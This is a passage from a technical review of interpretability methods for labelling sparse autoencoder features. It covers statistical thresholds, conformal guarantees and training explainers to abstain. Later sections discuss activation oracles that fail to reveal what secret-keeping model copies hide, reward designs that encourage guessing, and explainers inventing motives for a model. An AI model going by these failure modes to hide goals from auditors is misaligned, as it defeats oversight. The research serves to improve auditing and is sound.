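Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 increases the selective risk from 20% to 33%, because it removes the correct labels for D and E but keeps the wrong one for C. With thousands of components and a good confidence measure, the curve is smoother, but a stricter threshold is still not guaranteed to be safer.

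### The consensus filter

Bauer and colleagues tested a simple filter on the secret word task. It keeps an answer only if at least 80% of ten samples agree. Without the filter, 46.6% of the answers were right. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For 1,000 items, this works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 466 | 534 | 0 |
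| 80% agreement | 183 | 11 | 806 |

The filter discards 283 right answers and 523 wrong ones. Let g be the gain from a right answer and c the penalty for a wrong one. If abstaining carries no penalty, the filter is worth using when 523c > 283g, or when c is more than about 0.54g. The threshold formula, c/(g + c), gives the same break-even point, because 35% of the discarded answers were right and the formula equals 0.35 when c is 0.54g. If each abstention carries a penalty of 0.1g, the break-even point rises to about 0.70g.

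So the filter is worth using even when the penalty for an error is fairly small. But if that penalty is more than about 16.5 times the reward for a right answer, the 11 errors outweigh the 183 right answers, and it would be better to return nothing at all.

A stricter filter may be better even well below that limit, because 94.3% is an average. Suppose nine or ten samples agreed on 150 of the 194 accepted answers, and those answers were right 97% of the time. The other 44, with exactly eight samples agreeing, would then be right 85% of the time. With g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold for an individual answer is 0.9, so the pipeline should drop those 44. This raises the total value from 83 to 105, even though the average accuracy of all 194 answers is above the threshold. For the same reason, a 10% limit on selective risk is looser than a rule that every label must have at least a 90% chance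 of being right.

The secret word task always has an answer, so all 806 abstentions are false. Anyone building a pipeline should therefore test the filter separately on components without a meaning.

### Certifying a threshold by hand

A pipeline for a new model needs its own error estimate. The simplest way to get one is to have a person check a random sample of the accepted labels. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could well be higher.

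Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact bound for this. It is the error rate b that solves

Σ C(200, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)²⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to 10

The bound b is the true error rate at which the chance of finding 10 or fewer errors in the sample is 5%. Solving for b gives about 8.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so the pipeline can report a selective risk of at most 8.3% with 95% confidence.

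Certifying a limit of 5% with 200 labels would require no more than four errors. If the sample had no errors, 59 labels would be enough for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Checking more labels brings the bound closer to the observed rate. With 50 errors in 1,000 labels, an observed rate of 5%, the bound is about 6.3%.

The calculation assumes that someone fixed the threshold before looking at the results. Anyone who tries several thresholds and reports the best one has had several chances of a lucky sample. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. If 10 errors in 200 was the result at the chosen threshold, the bound becomes:

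| Thresholds tried | Allowed chance of error for each | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 12% |

The count of thresholds has to include any that someone tried and abandoned. The bound remains useful even after 100 attempts. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a similar result for a related method, where the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

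Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of thresholds they test by using a binary search, which needs only 13 for 5,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence while still answering 78% of the time. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%. Their proof sketch has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed, although the search chooses each one based on the previous result. Choosing the list of thresholds in advance and correcting for the whole list avoids this problem.

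Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to avoid the correction altogether. One tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. In this invented example, the limit is 10% and each row includes the labels from the rows above:

| Threshold | Labels checked | Wrong | Upper bound | Result |
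|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 2 | 7.7% | pass |
| 0.8 | 140 | 6 | 8.3% | pass |
| 0.7 | 200 | 10 | 8.3% | pass |
| 0.6 | 260 | 22 | 11.9% | fail, stop |

The pipeline uses 0.7. If the list had contained ten thresholds and the pipeline had used the Bonferroni correction, the bound at 0.7 would have been 10.4% and the threshold would have failed.

The order in which thresholds are tested must not depend on the results, and the first threshold needs enough labels. With only 25 labels, even a sample with no errors gives a bound of 11.3%, so the procedure would stop there without certifying any threshold.

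### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control, a newer family of methods, gives a different kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n checked examples and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For labels, the loss could be 1 if a component receives a wrong label and 0 if it receives a right one or none. The method then picks the most lenient threshold for which

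(number of wrong labels + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here the n components are a random sample from the whole SAE, including those the explainer would abstain on. With n = 200 and α = 5%, at most nine wrong labels may pass the threshold, since (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 5%.

The guarantee is that the next component has at most a 5% chance of receiving a wrong label. If the pipeline labels only 20% of components, a quarter of those labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. An auditor reading the labels cares about this share, the selective risk, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter, as it did in the ten-component example. For losses that can rise this way, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the basic method can miss its target by almost any amount.

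Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, repairs this for selective risk. The method picks the most lenient threshold at which the observed selective risk is at most α. The true risk can then exceed α by no more than

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1)

on average, where K is the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed. If the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones well, K is small. If the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, one example can move the threshold a long way and the guarantee becomes loose.

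In an experiment with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated the possible excess at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and just above it with one. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative and led to fewer answers.

A third method suits SAEs particularly well, because it starts from a large pool of machine-written labels and a small checked sample from the same pool. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, call it Conformal Labeling. It compares each unchecked label with the labels that turned out to be wrong:

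1. Check n random labels and note the confidences of the n₀ wrong ones.
2. Give each unchecked label a p-value, roughly the share of those wrong labels that had a higher confidence.
3. Multiply the p-value by the estimated number of wrong labels in the pool. This estimates how many wrong labels have at least that much confidence.
4. Accept as many labels as possible while this estimate stays below α times the number accepted.

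For example, a pipeline might have a pool of 10,000 labels and a sample of 200, of which 80 are wrong. If only four of those 80 have confidence above a given threshold, the method estimates that at most 10,000 × 5/201 ≈ 249 wrong labels in the pool are above it. If 5,000 labels in the pool are above the threshold, their estimated error rate is just under 5%, and the pipeline accepts them all.

With a target error rate of 5%, Conformal Labeling had an error rate of 4.72% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 11.32% for an existing method. In another test with the same target, it accepted 95% of the right answers, while the best alternative accepted 43%.

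All the guarantees in this family hold on average over many possible samples. They suit an organisation that labels new SAEs every week and can accept an occasional bad batch. A one-off safety audit has only one sample, and an unlucky sample could make its threshold too lenient. The exact bound is better for such an audit, even though it leads to more abstentions.

### What breaks the guarantee

All these methods assume that the checked labels and the new ones come from the same source. Changing the layer is enough to break this assumption. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracles performed best on activations from about 62% of the way through the model, and better still when given five neighbouring layers at once. The number of activations matters too. When an oracle had to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the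 last activation to 2.10 with the last 50.

A new model can have an even larger effect, as the accuracy gaps between the four oracles of Torrielli and colleagues show. New text can also cause problems, as it did for the features that stopped activating in Serbian Cyrillic. Any change to the explainer's prompt or sampling temperature is a problem too.

Even when nothing has changed, a guarantee can mislead because it covers the pool as a whole, and error rates can differ within the pool. Suppose 150 of the 200 checked labels came from late layers, with three wrong, and 50 came from early layers, with seven wrong. The overall bound is still 8.3%, but for the early layers alone, the observed error rate is 14% and the bound is about 25%.

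This problem is worst for auditors who look only at rare, alarming labels. Suppose a pipeline has accepted 10,000 labels, and 5% of them are wrong. Only 20 features really respond to deception, and the explainer labels all of them correctly. If 20 of the 500 wrong labels also mention deception, an auditor who searches for the word will find 40 labels, half of them wrong. The hand check would almost certainly have missed this, because a random sample of 200 labels contains, on average, fewer than one of those 40.

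*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes how, among thousands of features, many will correlate with any given behaviour by chance, and the usual ways of checking features do not correct for this. An auditor who picks the feature that best predicts lying, and then finds that its label mentions lying, has searched the whole SAE for that match, so it could be due to chance.

When a group of alarming labels is small, the solution is to check them all. Checking 40 labels takes less work than checking the original sample of 200, and a full check needs no statistical bound. For larger groups, the pipeline should draw a separate sample from only the labels that the auditor will read.

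### Separate thresholds for separate uses

Because the threshold depends on the costs, one threshold can't suit everyone who uses the labels. The costs here are invented, with g = 1:

| Use | Cost of a wrong label | Cost of abstaining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for features to study | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Summarising what an SAE contains | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Evidence in a safety audit | 49 | 1 | 0.96 |

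A researcher looking for features to study will test them anyway and loses a few minutes on each wrong label, but an auditor may base a decision about a model's release on a wrong label. The pipeline should therefore store every label with its confidence and let each user choose a threshold, instead of deleting the labels that fail the strictest one.

Thresholds can also differ between groups of components. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes give a better trade-off. The experiments used remote-sensing images from several kinds of sensor, but the same reasoning applies to explainers. If an explainer is overconfident about early layers and well calibrated on late ones, explanations with a stated confidence of 0.9 will be correct less often for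 early layers than for late ones.

Every extra group needs its own hand-checked sample, so splitting 200 checks among ten layers would leave 20 per layer, too few to certify that a layer's error rate is even as low as 10%. It is sensible to start with one sample for ordinary labels and another for labels that an audit will rely on, and to split further only where the checks show a clear difference in error rates.

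## Training explainers to abstain

A threshold can only discard labels that an explainer has already written. Training could teach the explainer to return no label, but the usual rewards encourage guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to how researchers grade models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none, so training for a high score always favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading.

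Explainer training can have the same flaw. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn an activation back into the text that produced it. A second model answers questions using only the rebuilt text, and a judge grades its answers from 0 to 1. If the second model declines to answer, the grade is 0, so a rebuilt text that invents a detail does at least as well on that question as one that leaves it out. However, another part of the reward penalises invented names and numbers. The activation oracle in their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.9% of the questions, but its average grade was 0.42.

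### A reward that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a label has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. With t = 0.8, a wrong label loses 4 points. At a confidence of 0.6, a label earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0, so the explainer should abstain. At 0.9, it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the explainer should give the label. This is Chow's rule with a free abstention. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but by the formula it is 3.)

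The same reward covers components with no describable meaning. Every label for them is wrong and loses 4 points, so abstaining is always better.

The difficulty is deciding which labels are right. Training needs far more grades than people can supply, so an automated scorer has to grade the labels, and the explainer will learn to write whatever labels score well. If the reward had been based on random test texts, "medical text" would have earned the full point for the disease feature, and the explainer would have learned to write broad labels instead of abstaining. The test therefore needs close negatives, which are similar texts that don't activate the feature.

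### Allowing "no pattern" in the prompt

The easiest option is to change the explainer's prompt, which needs no training. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target in the instructions, and the explainer's prompt could include it: "Return a label only if you are more than 80% sure it will pass a test on unseen texts. A right label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and 'no pattern' earns 0."

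Telling an explainer that it may abstain may not be enough to make it do so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Little has been published on how often explainers use a "no pattern" option, so anyone who adds one should test it.

A simple test is to run the explainer on the same components with targets of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The share of wrong labels should stay below 50%, 20% and 5%, and coverage should fall as the target rises. If coverage is the same at all three, the explainer isn't using the target. If the explainer passes, researchers looking for leads can use the same model as auditors who need evidence.

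### Planted components with no meaning

Fine-tuning an explainer to abstain requires examples for which "no pattern" is the right answer. Real components are a poor source of these, because a failed label can mean that the explainer missed a real pattern. A team could instead build components it knows to be meaningless. No published study seems to have trained an explainer on such components, so this method is a proposal.

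The closest precedent is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trains explainers to predict how adding a feature to a model's activations affects the output. The training answers take different forms depending on whether the output changed, so the explainer has to learn when to answer "no change", and the evaluation scores that judgement separately. But that answer only describes the effect of one intervention, and an explainer could learn to give it without learning to recognise a meaningless feature.

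Planted cases could come from three places:

| Planted case | Explainers it suits | Main problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from many unrelated features | Those that read texts | The marks and strengths may not look like those of one feature | Copy both from a real feature |
| Random vectors as long as real activations | Oracles and NLAs | Real activations share an average direction that random vectors lack | Match the average and spread of real activations |
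| Features of untrained models | Either kind | Many have a true label | Keep only those that fail the label tests |

Each of the 40 mixed snippets should come from a different feature. If they came from only two or three features, the right answer would be SEVERAL.

Random vectors are easy to make, but an oracle can easily tell them from real activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with the average activation, while a real activation has a similarity of about 0.71 if the average is as large as the variation around it. An oracle could therefore abstain on every random vector by checking this similarity, without learning anything about meaning. Matching the random vectors' average and spread to those of real activations removes this clue but may leave subtler ones.

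Untrained models are an unreliable source of examples with no pattern, because random weights can still produce describable features, as the experiments with randomised models and encoders showed. The control of Heap and colleagues, in which no token had a consistent representation, is a better source. Every planted case should still go through the label tests, and only those that fail should get "no pattern" as their training answer.

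Two checks can show whether the explainer has learned to detect artificial cases instead of meaningless ones. The first is to write simple rules that ignore meaning, such as counting marks or measuring similarity to the average activation, much as Chen did for fuzzing. If such a rule separates planted cases from real ones, the explainer can use it too. The second is to leave one kind of planted case out of training and then test the explainer on it. An oracle that abstains on random vectors but confidently labels activations from Heap and colleagues' control has learned to recognise random vectors.

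The training set also needs components that are hard to explain but do have a meaning, such as features that an explainer labelled correctly only on a later attempt. Otherwise the explainer could learn to call every hard-to-explain component meaningless.

The proportion of planted cases in training matters as well. Suppose half of the training cases are planted, but only 10% of real components lack a meaning. If the explainer gives a component a 60% chance of being meaningless, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Correcting for the lower share of meaningless components divides those odds by nine, which reduces the chance to 14%. Without this correction, the explainer would abstain far too often.

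Planted cases have an advantage over real ones because their builder knows why the explainer should abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that methods that train models to abstain often produce generic refusals, so it also trains the model to explain what is missing. Training on planted cases could reward an explainer only for giving the right code: NO-EVIDENCE for a component with three snippets, SEVERAL for a mixture of two features, and NO-PATTERN for a mixture of 40.

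### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Training might also improve the written confidence numbers that Torrielli and colleagues found nearly useless. The explainer could state a confidence q with each label and have the squared error of that confidence subtracted from its reward. A right label would then receive a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one would receive −q².

If the label has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the explainer states a confidence of q = p. For a label with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 gives 0.27.

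This reward doesn't teach the explainer to abstain. If the explainer reports its actual confidence p, its expected reward is p², so giving a label always scores at least as well as abstaining, which earns 0. Training makes the reported confidence more accurate, but someone still has to choose the threshold below which the explainer should abstain.

### Abstaining without abstention training

An early example from image classification uses a threshold to decide when to abstain. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can check, such as "has wings", and then classifies the image from those concepts alone. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) adds an exception to this design. If no concept has a probability above 0.75, the model withholds its concepts and classifies the image directly, so the user gets an answer without an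 explanation. This rule makes sense for handwritten digits, where only one concept applies to each image. If several concepts can apply, the model gives all of them, including doubtful ones, as long as one is above the threshold.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes a separate rejector that withholds low-quality explanations of individual predictions. *Dr. No* (2026) looks for SAE features inside a vision-language model that are more active when the model abstains than when it answers, so that amplifying them can make the model abstain more. For this search, the paper uses only cases in which the model actually abstained, because models often answer unanswerable questions. Anyone who tried this method on an explainer would need the same filter.

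The best evidence for keeping abstention out of training comes from *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It compared abstention with and without training for it on factual questions, at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Matching coverage matters because a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right may be no better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting abstention rates beside accuracy for the same reason.

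At a coverage of c, Zhang and colleagues split the selective risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis · (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the error rate before any training or abstention. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. Suppose an explainer writes 100 labels, 40 of them wrong. Training corrects four and teaches the explainer to abstain on 20 components, 16 of which had wrong labels. The risk is 0.40/0.80 − 0.05 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.25, or 20 wrong labels among 80.

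The abstention-trained model in their main comparison used TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the reward of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. On average, 84.3% of the trained model's abstentions replaced wrong answers. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the untrained model's answer probability and 84.6% for a threshold on how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

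Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and used a small classifier, which reads the model's internal states, to decide when to abstain. At the same coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train the model to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, and the classifier method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The bigger practical difference is that a user can change the classifier's threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed, although in theory t sets the threshold.

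Zhang and colleagues used only questions that have answers, so their results don't show whether a classifier can recognise a component with no clear meaning. The classifier would probably need planted cases of such components among its training examples. But training a small classifier takes less compute than training an explainer, and a mistake in the planted cases wouldn't make the explainer itself worse.

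### Why training can lead to too much abstention

An explainer can easily learn to abstain on everything, which avoids every error. If 40% of its labels are right at the start of training and t = 0.8, labelling everything scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2.0 per component, while abstaining on everything scores 0. The quickest way for the explainer to improve its score is to stop labelling, which it can learn long before it can tell good labels from bad ones.

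An explainer that always abstains may be unable to recover. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several outputs for the same input and reinforces the better ones. If all the outputs are abstentions, they all earn 0, so there is no better one to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues report that abstention-trained models tend to end up in a narrow, cautious range of answer rates, and cite work that attributes this to a vanishing training signal.

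One possible remedy is to start with a low target and raise it gradually. At t = 0.3, a wrong label loses only 0.43, so the same explainer would score about 0.14 per component by labelling everything. This gives it time to improve before wrong labels are penalized heavily, but nobody seems to have tested the schedule on explainers.

### Better questions for activation oracles

Bauer and colleagues reduced the incentive to guess by changing the training questions. In LatentQA, the usual question set for oracles, a model receives a complicated prompt and the oracle answers questions about specific details of it. Bauer and colleagues think the model's activations often don't contain the answers, in which case training rewards the oracle for making something up.

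To build their replacement question set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing only the old question set raised the oracle's score on AObench, their set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 means chance. Keeping the old questions but using the target model's own writing for a separate token-prediction task raised the score to 0.274. All the changes together, including more layers and a stronger injection of the activations, raised it to 0.435.

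The answers also became more specific, with the score on the vagueness test rising from 0.076 to 0.205. The hallucination score rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the effect on false claims is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about whether a higher score is better.

The new dataset removes many unanswerable questions but doesn't teach the oracle how to respond to them. An extension could keep some of these questions, with "the activations do not show this" as the correct answer. They would need to be chosen carefully, because Sonnet judges what is plausible without checking the activations. Bauer and colleagues suggest writing future questions about topics that recur when an NLA describes the same activation many times. Topics that appear only once could be candidates for the unanswerable set.

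### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 iterations, then for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. For each activation, the judge sees the preceding text, four sampled continuations and several NLA outputs. It gives each output a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims, and the reward becomes

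reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

with β = 0.0213, which makes the judge responsible for about half of the variation in reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that Bazzani and Mossing had injected into the activations, but did about as well as before on the other tests. Opus's rating of their vagueness rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

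In an earlier attempt, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the explanations grew vague and hedged. One source text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

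That wording hides an abstention. The NLA has stopped naming the university, but a reader cannot tell whether the activation lacked the name or the NLA has learned to avoid names. A pipeline would also count the text as a description, so its coverage would look unchanged. "A university, name unclear" would be shorter and make the abstention explicit.

Penalising vagueness as well doesn't fully solve this. The judge's instructions for the 50-iteration phase already give almost no credit for statements that are true but empty. They also penalise false details heavily, so an NLA that cannot recover the name still scores higher with an empty statement than with a guess. Rewarding the NLA for saying explicitly that a detail is missing would give it a third option.

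The instructions have a more serious gap for auditors. Claims that the judge cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state, are neither rewarded nor penalized. An NLA can therefore invent a motive for the model without lowering this part of its reward, and auditors often want to know about motives.

### Why reconstruction does not teach honesty

Without a judge, an NLA's only goal is to help rebuild the activation. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much truth this requires. Researchers trained two NLAs that differed only in the summaries used for the initial fine-tuning. One set contained Claude's normal summaries of the source texts, and the other contained statements that Claude had made false on purpose. A judge then counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text:

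| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after fine-tuning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA less truthful.

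Even in the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the last token of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the part about that token, reached 0.67. Apparently, a few accurate words can be enough for most of the reconstruction, even if the rest of the text is false.

In another run, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations. The NLA's output has a length limit, and a fixed sentence takes up space without helping reconstruction. A fixed warning that the description may be wrong would presumably disappear just as quickly.

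*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same deterioration in three open models. As reconstruction improved, the text became more useful for answering questions, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. A combined index of these two problems correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

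These percentages probably overstate how many claims are false, because a true claim about what the model was computing counts as unsupported if the text doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their NLAs for Claude. The results may differ because the models do, but neither suggests that improving an NLA's reconstruction lowers its rate of false claims.

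Lek and colleagues also identify a reason why partial knowledge goes unrewarded. They scale all activations to length 1. If μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit a text z, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If it points left or right, the text "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the options. But left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no text. An NLA that has narrowed the direction down to two opposites therefore doesn't reduce the expected error by reporting them.

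Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise with the help of the text. If the noisy copy could have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. The change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, with similar usefulness overall:

| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
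| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still lack support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour unsupported wording.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that no reward of this type can be enough. Reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, and a text can do that without describing it, as a shelf number does for a library book. Some NLA texts have passed stronger tests. When the Anthropic team changed a planned rhyme in an NLA's text from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model by the resulting difference, the model rhymed with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention provided good evidence for that particular text, which the reconstruction score could not have done.

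### Learned blind spots

Explainers may also fill gaps with what they learned in training instead of reading the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) concludes that they may need training on the same data as the model they inspect, which would be consistent with this. However, training an oracle on the activations of the model under investigation can make it worse at finding what that model hides.

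Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, set up the secret word task with copies of Qwen3-8B that hint at "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained one oracle on the original model and others on the secret-keeping copies, all with the same questions. On copies trained only on the secret word task, the oracles named the word this often:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
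|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot is specific to the word it was trained on. When a copy kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, oracles trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

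A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracles' internal states well above chance, so the oracles had not lost the information. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 also made the word more probable again, so the failure arises between the internal state and the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism. One plausible cause is that the secret word left a trace in all the training activations, so the trace never helped distinguish between answers and the oracles learned to ignore it.

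Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the differences between them were smaller. The study also covers only one base model and five invented secrets, so the results might differ for a real hidden goal.

The failing oracles often remained confident in a wrong word, so a confidence threshold would not have caught them. Training such an oracle to abstain could make the problem harder to notice, because it might return NO-PATTERN for the concept that the model hides. An auditor should therefore also query a second oracle, trained on the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, and treat as a lead any concept that only the second oracle reports.

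## Checking whether "no coherent concept" verdicts are right

An explainer that is allowed to abstain can make two kinds of error. It can abstain on a component that has a describable meaning (a false abstention), or it can label a noisy feature, meaning one whose activating examples share no coherent pattern (a false label).

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish false labels from false abstentions. Suppose two pipelines each judge the same 100 features, half of them noisy. The first labels all 50 meaningful features correctly but also labels 30 of the noisy ones. The second abstains on all 50 noisy features and on 30 of the meaningful ones, and labels the other 20 correctly. Both are right about 70 features, but 30 of the first pipeline's 80 labels are false, while the second's 30 errors are all false abstentions.

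False abstentions are harder to catch than wrong labels. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis that unseen texts can refute. "No coherent concept" means that no possible label would work, so refuting it requires finding one that does.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

The most direct evidence on these verdicts comes from DECODE, an interface that Kim and colleagues built for diagnosing failed labels. They used all 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation strengths. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each wrote a label for each feature, and every label was given fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

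Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience each spent about two hours reviewing the features separately. They first looked for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another activated on "state". They then judged whether the labels fitted the examples and, if not, whether the explainers had missed a pattern or there was none.

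Nobody can inspect 16,384 features in two hours, so a classifier extended each expert's verdicts to the rest. In each cell, the first number counts the features the expert labelled by hand and the second is the total after the classifier had finished:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| Missed syntax (a shared prefix, for example) | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
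| Missed context (a shared topic or tone) | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |
| Noisy | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |

The noisy class therefore holds 43%, 45% and 46% of the SAE, but each figure is based on 25 or fewer noisy verdicts made by a person.

The classifier is a weak point because it bases this decision on 11 numbers and not on the examples themselves. The numbers summarise the scores, the agreement among the three explainers and the activation statistics. If all three explainers miss the same pattern, the scores and the agreement will probably be low, just as they are for noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when different causes produce the same profile.

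### Opposite errors with the same overall score

To measure the quality of the verdicts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. They also tested a rule that used only automatic measurements, including the average label score, and no human judgement. Recall is the share of a category's features that a method finds:

| | Score-only rule | Individual experts |
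|---|---|---|
| Recall on noisy features | 10% | 67–87% |
| Recall on well-explained features | 84% | 55–75% |
| Recall on incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.36 | 0.37–0.41 |

The rule accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts identified most of those as noisy but rejected many more good labels than the rule did. Macro-F1 barely reflects this difference. It combines precision P (the share of verdicts that are right) and recall R into 2PR/(P + R) for each category, then averages the five categories with equal weight.

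The rule may have been unusually lenient. Its cut-off for a good label was an average score of 0.35, while guessing would get 0.5 on each of the three scores. If the average is on the same scale, the rule accepted labels that did worse than guessing. The 58% is a good reason to be cautious about default settings, but a pipeline that requires 70 right answers out of 100 should do better.

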